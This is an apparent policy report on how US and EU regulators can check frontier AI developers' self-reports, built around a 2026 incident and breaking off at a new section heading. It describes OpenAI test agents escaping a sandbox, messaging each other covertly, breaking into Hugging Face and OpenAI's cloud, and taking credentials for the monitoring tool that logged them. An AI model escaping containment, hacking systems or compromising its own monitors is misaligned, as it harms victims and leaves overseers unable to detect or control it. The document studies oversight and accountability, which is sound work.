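# Who can check what frontier AI developers tell governments

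## What developers report and what checking it would take

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using computing power above a legal threshold. Governments in the United States and the European Union increasingly require these companies to describe how they train their models, what safeguards they use and what goes wrong. Most of this information reaches officials as a self-report, which is a developer's account, to a government or the public, of its own models, safeguards or incidents. Some agencies can demand the documents behind the account or test the model themselves, but others have little beyond the account.

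### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each one. They were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed computing environment cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what outsiders know about the preceding weeks comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

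By that account, an internal OpenAI team saw the first signs around 26 May, when agents were leaving messages for one another on a software server and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found agents using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server went down late on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that someone had administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and began closing the security holes they had found. When cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not yet aware of the message board or its significance.

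Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its own security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI agent system, said the company did not know which model was behind it, and reported that it had told law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led to an internal investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Two of these matched credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in, which linked the two cases. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

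It is less clear what the US government knew and who told it. On 23 July, Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) cited a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities. Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI contacted it about the attack, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which drew on Reuters' reporting.

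Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's post, that its agent was the source of the break-in. OpenAI's own report puts the discovery on 20 July. Under a law with a 72-hour reporting deadline, those four days could decide whether a company had reported on time, and only OpenAI's internal messages could settle which date is right. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside assessment published on the same day as OpenAI's report, did not cover the company's investigation or its report. It is also disputed whether any law required OpenAI to report the break-in, because the model that carried out most of it was an internal model that the company had never released.

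Hugging Face noticed because it was the victim. Dangerous activity that stays inside a developer may have no outside victim to notice it, and a government that cannot check reports may miss it too. That activity includes misuse by the company's own leaders. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run internal models without the refusals and filters that customers encounter, and that someone with the right permissions could use such a model to cause harm.

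### Claims about training, safeguards and incidents

Developers' claims about training cover the data and the amount of calculation used, known as compute. The compute figure matters legally because thresholds determine which companies the rules cover. The developer has the training logs and datasets, while the data centre operator, sometimes a separate company, has records of what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which data centre operators would keep a transcript of each training run, with copies of the model saved during training and everything needed to repeat the run, including the random seed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how the chips themselves could issue signed measurements of their work, which a regulator could compare with a reporting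 threshold.

Proving that a developer did *not* train something is harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes compute accounting, in which the operator produces a receipt for every job its chips ran, and the calculations in all the receipts must add up to the full capacity of the data centres. If they do, and no receipt describes a forbidden run, there was no spare capacity for a hidden one. If the receipts cover only 95% of capacity, a hidden run could have used as much as the remaining 5%. The method assumes that the regulator knows about every data centre and that nobody has forged the receipts. These chip and record-keeping methods are proposals, and for now a government that receives a compute figure mostly relies on the developer's own calculations.

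Claims about safeguards cover a developer's published framework for managing catastrophic risk, its security measures, and the results of its model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An outsider can recreate some of this evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and confirm that the model they are examining is the one customers use. The developer holds the rest of the evidence, such as release checklists and escalation logs. Auditors can use these records, along with staff interviews, to check whether people followed the written procedure.

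According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. This can make it hard to say what would count as breaking one. The report also found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

On 21 July, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated", but its August report traced unauthorised internet access back to May. Rerunning the tests would not have caught this problem, because the evidence was in alert records, server logs and the memories of the people on call.

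After an incident, an outsider sometimes holds part of the evidence. Hugging Face's log of the attack ran to more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI held the rest, the traces that record what each agent did step by step. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the traces in redacted form. When the damage stays inside the company, there is no second set of records to compare. On 19 July OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. An investigator of that episode would have to rely on OpenAI's logs, and the agents had obtained credentials for part of the system that produced those logs.

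Outsiders may be unable to check even how a developer labels a model. On 21 July OpenAI called the stronger of the two models in the attack "pre-release". A week later it wrote that the model was a research prototype never intended for the public, a claim that only internal planning documents could confirm.

### The steps of verification power

A government can go about checking such claims in six ways. In rough order of how far each takes officials beyond the company's own account, they are:

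1. Receive a report. The agency reads what the developer sends. For internal models, Kwon and Casper note, the California and New York laws require summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data, so officials must accept the company's description.
2. Ask for more. An official can put follow-up questions, but without a power to compel answers the company decides what to send.
3. Compel documents or testimony. A subpoena is a legally enforceable order to hand over records or to testify. Alabama's attorney general sent one to OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Whoever drafts the order still has to know what to ask for.
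4. Test the model. Officials, or experts working for them, run it and watch what it does. They no longer depend on the company's description of the results, though they do depend on the company to supply the right model. A test also tells them nothing about whether staff dismissed an alert in June.
5. Inspect premises and systems. Officials look for themselves. US nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug makers must let inspectors into their production facilities, a comparison that *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) draws.
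6. Require an independent audit. The law makes the developer open its systems and records to an outside body, which checks the company's claims against evidence. The agency then relies on the auditor's skill and independence.

The order is only rough. A three-week audit with access to little more than the model could easily reveal less than a well-targeted subpoena. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem near the bottom of the list. To show that a model falls under its jurisdiction, an agency may need to know how much compute went into it and what the company uses it for, but the agency cannot demand those facts until it has shown jurisdiction.

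### Authority and capacity

Legal authority gives an agency the right to take one of these steps, but it also needs technical capacity, meaning the staff, tools and computing power to learn anything from it. An agency with a subpoena could receive millions of lines of agent logs and have nobody who can read them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", which it links to pay too low to compete for specialists. US federal authority over incidents is also incomplete. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no law specifying what counts as an incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate.

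Hugging Face, by contrast, had the capacity to investigate but no right to see anything on OpenAI's side. It used its own AI tools to reconstruct the attack in hours, work that would usually take days, but without that access it could not name the model. Commercial providers' safety filters had blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to switch to an openly available model on its own machines. Any agency that plans to rely on commercial AI for this kind of work could face the same problem.

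### Errors, omissions and falsehoods

How much power and skill an agency needs also depends on what is wrong with the report. An honest error is a false statement that the company believes. Suppose OpenAI had written to a regulator on 28 June that the previous day's alert was harmless. That would have been badly wrong but, judging by the published record, sincere. Better monitoring inside the company might have prevented the error, but a fine for lying would not have. Heavy penalties may even do harm. Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, warned in Buie-Moltz's article *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that companies might hide vulnerabilities if they feared that reporting them would automatically bring punishment.

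An omission leaves out something that would change the reader's view. OpenAI's original statement of 21 July, which called its findings preliminary, mentioned neither the May observations nor the June alert. Its writers may not have known about either, and an outsider cannot tell whether they withheld the facts or didn't know them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. In a statement that Smalley (2026) quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Without the details, a regulator cannot tell whether the other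 incidents were trivial or as bad as Hugging Face.

Technical records can show that a developer's statement was false, but proving that the falsehood was deliberate takes internal messages or testimony showing that someone at the company knew. Much misleading reporting contains no deliberate falsehood. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares AI companies with financial firms that game their stress tests. A developer that publishes only its favourable test results, for example, may not have reported any false numbers.

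Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much dishonesty they could catch:

| Level of assurance | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Any intentional concealment |
| Moderate | Months; log samples, incident records, staff interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
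| High | Years; full access to models, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, $1 million or more for a moderate one and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. When they wrote in January 2026, only limited audits were achievable. They thought moderate ones could follow by mid-year and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. So auditors at the time could find a careless developer's more obvious mistakes, but would largely have had to trust what a dishonest developer told them.

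There are four main views on how to make developers' self-reports reliable. One is that governments should trust the reports and punish false ones. Another is that a regulator should have the power to demand documents and test models itself. A third is that governments should investigate after something has gone wrong, using subpoenas under laws that apply to businesses in general. The fourth is that independent auditors and evaluators who work inside the companies should do the checking.

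## Trusting self-reports and punishing false ones: California, New York and the EU fines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to relying entirely on developers' own reports and punishing false ones. Large developers write their own safety rules, publish them and report on how they follow them. No official visits a laboratory or runs a model. If a company breaks its own rules, fails to report or makes a false statement, the state can ask a court for a fine. New York has adopted much the same design. The EU's AI Act sets a far larger fine for misleading answers, but it also includes powers to demand documents and test models.

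### The case for disclosure and liability

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the fullest version of the argument in a letter supporting the bill. The letter appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic praised the bill for using "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, a stricter bill that failed in 2024. An agency that writes technical mandates has to know which tests and safeguards work, and these may change with the next model. Under SB 53, each company makes that judgement and the state holds it to what it decided.

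Anthropic also wrote in the letter that, without a law, competition could give developers "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A company that publishes an alarming test result may lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing. If every large developer has to publish, the rival's advantage shrinks.

The cost is low because most of the paperwork already existed. Anthropic listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with safety policies similar to its own. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly, estimated that the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, might need a few million dollars a year. Hiring enforcement staff would cost the state's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate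 audit of one company would cost $1 million or more.

Self-reporting also helps protect trade secrets, because officials who never receive a model's code cannot leak it. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, along with details that would weaken their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thought even SB 53 required too much disclosure. They warned that Cal OES would have to keep criminals and foreign adversaries from obtaining the risk summaries it received.

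State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it would show that "safety does not stifle success". The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. In his signing statement, quoted by the compliance company Secure Privacy, Governor Gavin Newsom called the law "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies" and stressed that the AI industry would continue to thrive.

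Newsom's expert working group, whose June 2025 report shaped the bill, drew a lesson from tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. If a company has to publish its internal findings, outsiders can compare them with its advertising. The example is good support for requiring disclosure but less support for relying on it alone. Leaks and lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies by revealing their internal documents, and a company willing to deceive the public could also have published a misleading summary of its research.

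The working group's slogan was "trust, but verify", which Wiener adopted in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release. The bill then included some verification through independent audits, but California's legislators dropped the audits before passing it. US securities law resembles the July version. Listed companies report on themselves and face penalties for lying, but they must also pay independent auditors to check their accounts.

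### What legislators cut from SB 53

SB 1047, also by Wiener, would have gone much further. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and allowed the attorney general to request unredacted records. If a model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for repeat offences. One draft would also have expanded the crime of perjury, according to the bill text on LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site. Perjury is lying under oath, so presumably developers would have had to swear to some of what they told the state.

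Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but in his veto message he called for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were "clear and enforceable". Wiener tried again with SB 53.

The penalty in California's SB 53 changed as the bill moved through the legislature. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill with an unspecified civil penalty. A later draft set the maximum at $10 million. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly amended the bill on the floor on 5 September. The changes were large enough that the bill had to go back to committee. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows that, at the hearing on 11 September, the chair allowed two witnesses on each side and gave them two minutes each. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

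The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what had changed since the bill last came before it. Three of the cuts bear directly on false reports:

- Legislators removed the independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft had several tiers of penalty for violations of different seriousness.
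- They exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

They also raised the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries.

The committee said the changes addressed opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, said more bluntly that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. The business groups still objected. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

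They had a point about late and missing documents. The good-faith exemption applies only to false statements, so a company that misses a reporting deadline by honest mistake has still broken the law. But the penalty depends on severity, and a court could make it very small. The audits are harder to replace, because auditors would have regularly given the attorney general evidence that did not come from the company's own publicity.

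Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Wiener now considers it a mistake that the narrower compromise law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

### Which false statements break California law

The prohibition is in section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added. It has two parts:

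- No frontier developer may make a statement that is "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them.
- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about whether it has implemented, or complies with, its own frontier AI framework.

Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

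The law covers false statements only on certain subjects, but whoever the audience is. A developer could break it in a blog post, a technical report on a new model or a confidential filing to Cal OES. A false figure for training compute might not be covered, though, unless it misled people about catastrophic risk. That's an odd gap, since training compute is what brings a developer under the law.

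A company's defence under SB 53 requires both good faith and reasonableness, so the company could still be in breach if its executives sincerely repeat a claim they should have checked. In practice this is close to a negligence standard, so descriptions of SB 53 as a law against lying slightly understate its scope.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", and that description shows how a case might go. The attorney general would first have to argue that it was a statement about managing catastrophic risk, which is plausible, though not certain, for an environment meant to contain models with advanced hacking skills. The description was probably material, since anyone reading about the break-in would want to know how good the containment had been. OpenAI could reply that the people who wrote it believed it. Whether their belief was reasonable is a harder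 question, because another team in the company had seen agents reaching the internet in May. A court would have to decide how much one part of a company should know about another before the company makes a public statement.

Omissions are even harder to punish. A report that mentions three successful tests but leaves out a fourth that failed may be misleading. A developer that says nothing has made no statement, so the attorney general would have to rely on a specific duty to publish or report.

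SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but under section 22757.15 only large developers face a fine, of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up with billions in investment and little revenue could break the ban without facing any penalty under SB 53. The state might use general consumer law instead, since the Act leaves other laws in place. Only the attorney general can sue for the SB 53 penalty, which rules out suits by Cal OES, rival companies and members of the public.

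Large developers can also face the same fine for failing to follow their own frameworks. This is a real improvement, because it makes a formerly voluntary promise enforceable. But the company writes the promise, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the frameworks typically lack numerical risk thresholds. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, the state will struggle to show that the company broke that promise or lied about keeping it. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Lawyers would presumably advise a cautious company to promise less.

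### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES, which coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters, also runs an online reporting portal under SB 53. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and members of the public can use the portal to report critical safety incidents, as defined in the Act. Large developers also use it to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models.

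Under the Act, an incident report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer must file it within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If it later learns more, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

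Summaries for internal models are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable" schedule by telling Cal OES in writing.

Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass them on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027 it must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

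SB 53 does not let Cal OES require a company to answer questions or hand over the logs underlying a report, and it does not let the agency test the model or inspect an office. Staff can write to a company with questions, but the law sets no penalty for declining to answer. If a report describes an incident as contained, Cal OES has no right to the server log that would show whether that is true.

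The attorney general is better placed than Cal OES to check a report, because that office can issue investigative subpoenas under other laws. Cal OES can forward a report it finds suspicious, but it may not suspect a false one, because a short report can be consistent and completely wrong.

California's public records law does not apply to the incident reports or the internal-model summaries, so journalists, researchers and rival companies cannot request them and look for errors. There are good reasons to keep the details of an open security hole private, but the exemption also means that the documents about the least visible models have the fewest readers. Developers must keep, for five years, unredacted versions of the documents they do publish, which preserves some evidence for a later investigation.

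### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalty clause, *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists the same four violations as California's: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large frontier developers face the penalty, and only the attorney general can seek it.

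Repeat offenders therefore risk larger fines in New York than in California, but New York also lowered its maximums before the law was final. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version that passed both houses of New York's legislature in 2025 had maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The final maximums are a tenth of those, the same reduction California made.

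New York also has a shorter deadline for reporting an incident, 72 hours compared with 15 days in California. Officials hear sooner, but developers have less time to find out what happened, so their reports may contain more honest mistakes.

The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department already examines the books of banks and insurers, but it does so under banking and insurance laws, which do not extend to AI developers. The new office may examine whatever developers have to file, but section 1427 does not list refusing to answer its questions as a violation. If a company refused, the attorney general could seek a penalty only by showing that it had withheld a document the Act required or had committed one of the other three violations.

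### The EU fine for misleading information

The EU fine is much larger. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Paragraph 1(b) covers a provider that fails to comply with a request for information under Article 91 or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

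The word "incomplete" matters in practice. In California, the attorney general would have to argue that an omission made a statement misleading. In the EU, if the Commission asks for all incidents since May and the company carelessly leaves out those from June, the answer is incomplete, and that may be enough for a fine. The Commission also chooses the question, so a company has less room to avoid a difficult subject.

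Paragraph 1(b) mainly covers answers to the Commission, so it would not obviously apply to a false statement in a blog post. The post could still be evidence that the company had broken another part of the Act. California's rule covers such public statements more directly.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that give the Commission misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of turnover. Some commentary gives the maximum as 1%, but that figure comes from Article 99, which sets a ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% for giving false information in reply to a request from national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.

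The Commission will not necessarily impose the maximum fine, because it has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Lying to a US federal agency

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, a general federal law that long predates AI, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement, or hide a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The speaker need not be under oath. If a developer's executive deliberately misled the FBI about an AI incident, prosecutors would probably consider this law first.

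Individuals can go to prison for up to five years, or longer in terrorism cases. The usual maximum fine is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, but a separate sentencing law allows fines of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. The threat of prison affects the person who signs the report more directly than a corporate fine does, because the company can't take that punishment for them.

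The federal false-statement offence does not require anyone to report anything. A company that tells federal agencies nothing has usually made no false statement to them. Prosecutors must also prove that the person knew the statement was false, so carelessness is not enough. Reports to Cal OES or the New York office will usually fall outside the federal offence because they go to a state.

SB 53 could change this because it lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's. Developers can then comply by following the federal rule, and a developer that did so would risk prosecution under section 1001 if it lied in its reports to a federal agency.

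| Law | Who can face a penalty | Which statements | Fault | Maximum | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large frontier developers | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management or the company's framework | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Statements prohibited by section 1421(4) of the Act | Penalty clause adds no separate test | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | State attorney general |
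| AI Act, Article 101(1)(b) | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, with court review |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Any person or organisation | Materially false statements, or concealment, in a federal matter | Knowing and wilful | Usually five years in prison; fines of $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organisations, or twice the gain or loss | US Department of Justice |

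### When lying pays

The view depends on penalties making honesty the better choice. A simple model of deterrence compares the gain from lying, G, with the expected penalty, which is the chance of a successful case, p, times the fine, F. For a company that cares only about money, lying pays when

G > p × F.

The chance p is lower than the chance that someone notices. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone spots a false statement, a 50% chance that the attorney general then sues, and a 40% chance that the state wins. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the chance shrinks. At 10%, the maximum fines work out as follows:

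| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| SB 53 before the cuts | $10 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| RAISE Act as first passed, later violation | $30 million | $3 million |
| Article 101, company with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | €30 million |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.1 million an hour, so a single maximum fine under SB 53 is less than an hour's revenue. The maximum EU fine for the same company is about 11 days' revenue.

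Suppose a false safety claim lets the company release a model on time instead of a week late, and that this is worth $10 million. Under SB 53, one $1 million fine would not deter the company even if the state were certain to win, because the fine is smaller than the gain. Under Article 101, ignoring the difference between dollars and euros, a fine of €300 million would match the gain if the Commission had only about a 3.3% chance of success.

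The loss of the audits also matters, because its effect multiplies that of the lower maximum penalty. If regular audits had raised the chance of a successful case from 10% to 30%, the expected cost under the earlier draft would have been $3 million. Without audits and with the lower maximum, it is $100,000, one-thirtieth as much.

Under SB 53, a developer that has broken its own framework can have a financial incentive to hide it. The penalty for the breach is up to $1 million, and a developer that admits it might pay the full amount. If it conceals the breach with a false statement, it risks a second $1 million penalty, but it pays nothing unless someone finds out. At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost of concealment is 10% of the combined $2 million, or $200,000. The attorney general could treat an honest company leniently, and a court could set a low penalty, but SB 53 doesn't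 guarantee a reduction for admitting a breach.

The federal fine of up to twice the gain differs because it grows with what the liar stood to make. Such a fine removes the profit from lying when the chance of paying it is above 50%. That likelihood is hard to reach for a crime that requires proof of what someone knew, so the risk of prison probably matters more for individuals.

### How to count violations

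The figures so far assume one violation, but SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. Suppose a company makes the same false claim about its safeguards in the technical reports for ten models and in four quarterly summaries to Cal OES. A court might treat this as one continuing violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as 14 violations, with a maximum of $14 million. In New York, the maximum for 14 violations would be $40 million if "subsequent" simply means later in time, with $1 million for the first and $39 million for the other 13. If "subsequent" means after a court has found one violation, the maximum would be $14 million.

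Even counting violations generously would add only limited deterrence. If California had a 10% chance of success, it would need to prove about 100 violations and win the maximum fine for each to deter a company that stands to gain $10 million.

Courts in consumer cases have counted each communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but there were a great many brochures and other communications. A safety framework on a website is a single document, though thousands of people may read it. Until a court rules on a case under SB 53, nobody can say with much confidence whether the maximum for a repeated falsehood is $1 million or several hundred times that.

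### Reputation

Supporters of disclosure might reply that fines deter developers less than the risk of losing customers, staff and the goodwill of governments if they are caught lying about safety. If a company with $10 billion in annual revenue expected to lose 1% of it after exposure, the loss would be $100 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss would be $10 million, which is 100 times the expected fine of $100,000. On this view, the purpose of SB 53 is to make companies publish their promises so that breaking one will embarrass them.

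This seems right for published documents, but much less so for the confidential reports to Cal OES, where a false statement may never become public. Admitting a serious failure also damages a company's reputation, so the company has a reputational reason to be honest only if being caught in a lie would do extra damage. If customers are nearly as upset by the failure as by the cover-up, a cynical company may decide to lie and risk being caught. Confidential reporting helps a bit here, because a company can tell the state about a failure without telling its customers.

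OpenAI's recent behaviour is consistent with both views. It published a long and unflattering account of the Hugging Face incident. It also asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and gone to the FBI before OpenAI first spoke publicly. It's hard to know what OpenAI would have published about an incident that nobody else had seen.

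### Penalties so far

California does not appear to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the law (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) covers a new allegation the group made in September.

The state's biggest case against a frontier developer rests on different legal grounds. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

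Much of the case is nonetheless about false reassurance. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by repeatedly assuring them that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Section 22757.12(e) might cover such assurances, but the complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition and public nuisance laws. These older laws have some advantages for a prosecutor. They don't require a link to catastrophic risk, and they let the state ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties.

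The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and has not yet announced a fine for misleading information. New York's penalties begin on 1 January 2027. Cal OES's first annual report is due from the same date. The law requires anonymised totals, so readers will not be able to match an incident to a company or check whether the company described it correctly.

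## A regulator that can demand documents and test models: the European Union

Fines for false statements work only if someone can show that a statement was false. The EU gives a public authority its own access to the evidence. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, working mainly through its AI Office, has had the power to demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose AI model, test the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The AI Act also requires companies whose models fall into its top category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, to assess and reduce large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

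### The case for public access

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament and a lead negotiator of the AI Act, has argued since the summer incidents that the Commission should use these powers. Benifei told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the AI Office can get access to models, run independent evaluations and "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models". Benifei wants clearer rules and fines large enough to deter, enforced by an office with political backing and technical expertise, but does not want to ban research.

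A company that writes its own report chooses what to cover, but a regulator with a right to documents can ask about what the company left out. Testing also lets the regulator check claims without relying on the company's honesty. If a company reports that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and the AI Office then gets the model to write working attack code, the test shows that the report is wrong, even if the company believed it.

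Before August, the Commission could see frontier models only if companies volunteered them, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, which also reported that OpenAI had offered it access to a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with its Mythos model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that once the new powers started, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* noted that Anthropic did offer the cybersecurity agency access, and quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's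 vice-president for technology, as saying that from August such access would "become mandatory" where necessary.

Some supporters of the powers worried that the Commission would be too timid to use them. Just before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations sent the Commission a letter urging it to act "with confidence and resolve" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

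### From a request for information to a recall

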